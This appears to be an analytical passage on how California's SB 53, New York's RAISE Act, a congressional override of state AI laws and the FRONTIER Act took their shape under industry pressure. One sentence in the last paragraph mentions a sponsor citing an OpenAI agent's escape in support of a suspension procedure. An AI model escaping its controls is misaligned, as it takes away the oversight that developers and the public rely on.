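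Between June and December 2025, California enacted SB 53, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Hochul might have wanted a law closer to California's even if no company had asked for one.

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states and could have enacted the strict versions alone, so the cuts weren't made to win Republican votes either. Not every weak clause, then, can be blamed on the search for cross-party support. In Congress, the override is more plausibly a concession made for Republican votes, because Trump's officials wanted one. But much of the industry wanted it too, and Roy's objection shows that it also loses some Republican votes.

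Arguments and interests are hard to separate completely, because companies oppose bills by making arguments. Newsom and Hochul govern states whose economies depend heavily on technology and finance, and warnings about lost investment may have persuaded them on the merits. The case for SB 53 also emphasized transparency more after the veto. An argument for transparency gives legislators no reason to ban a release, so it may have made the weaker law seem complete. But because the new argument followed the veto, it was probably more a response to the opposition than a separate cause of the weaker law.

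A bill can also gain clauses while the industry is objecting, as the FRONTIER Act did. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the June draft. A Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the OpenAI agent's escape, which gave sponsors a concrete reason to defend the new suspension procedure. The hearings, time limits and ban on improvised White House orders that came with the procedure may also have made it easier for companies to accept.
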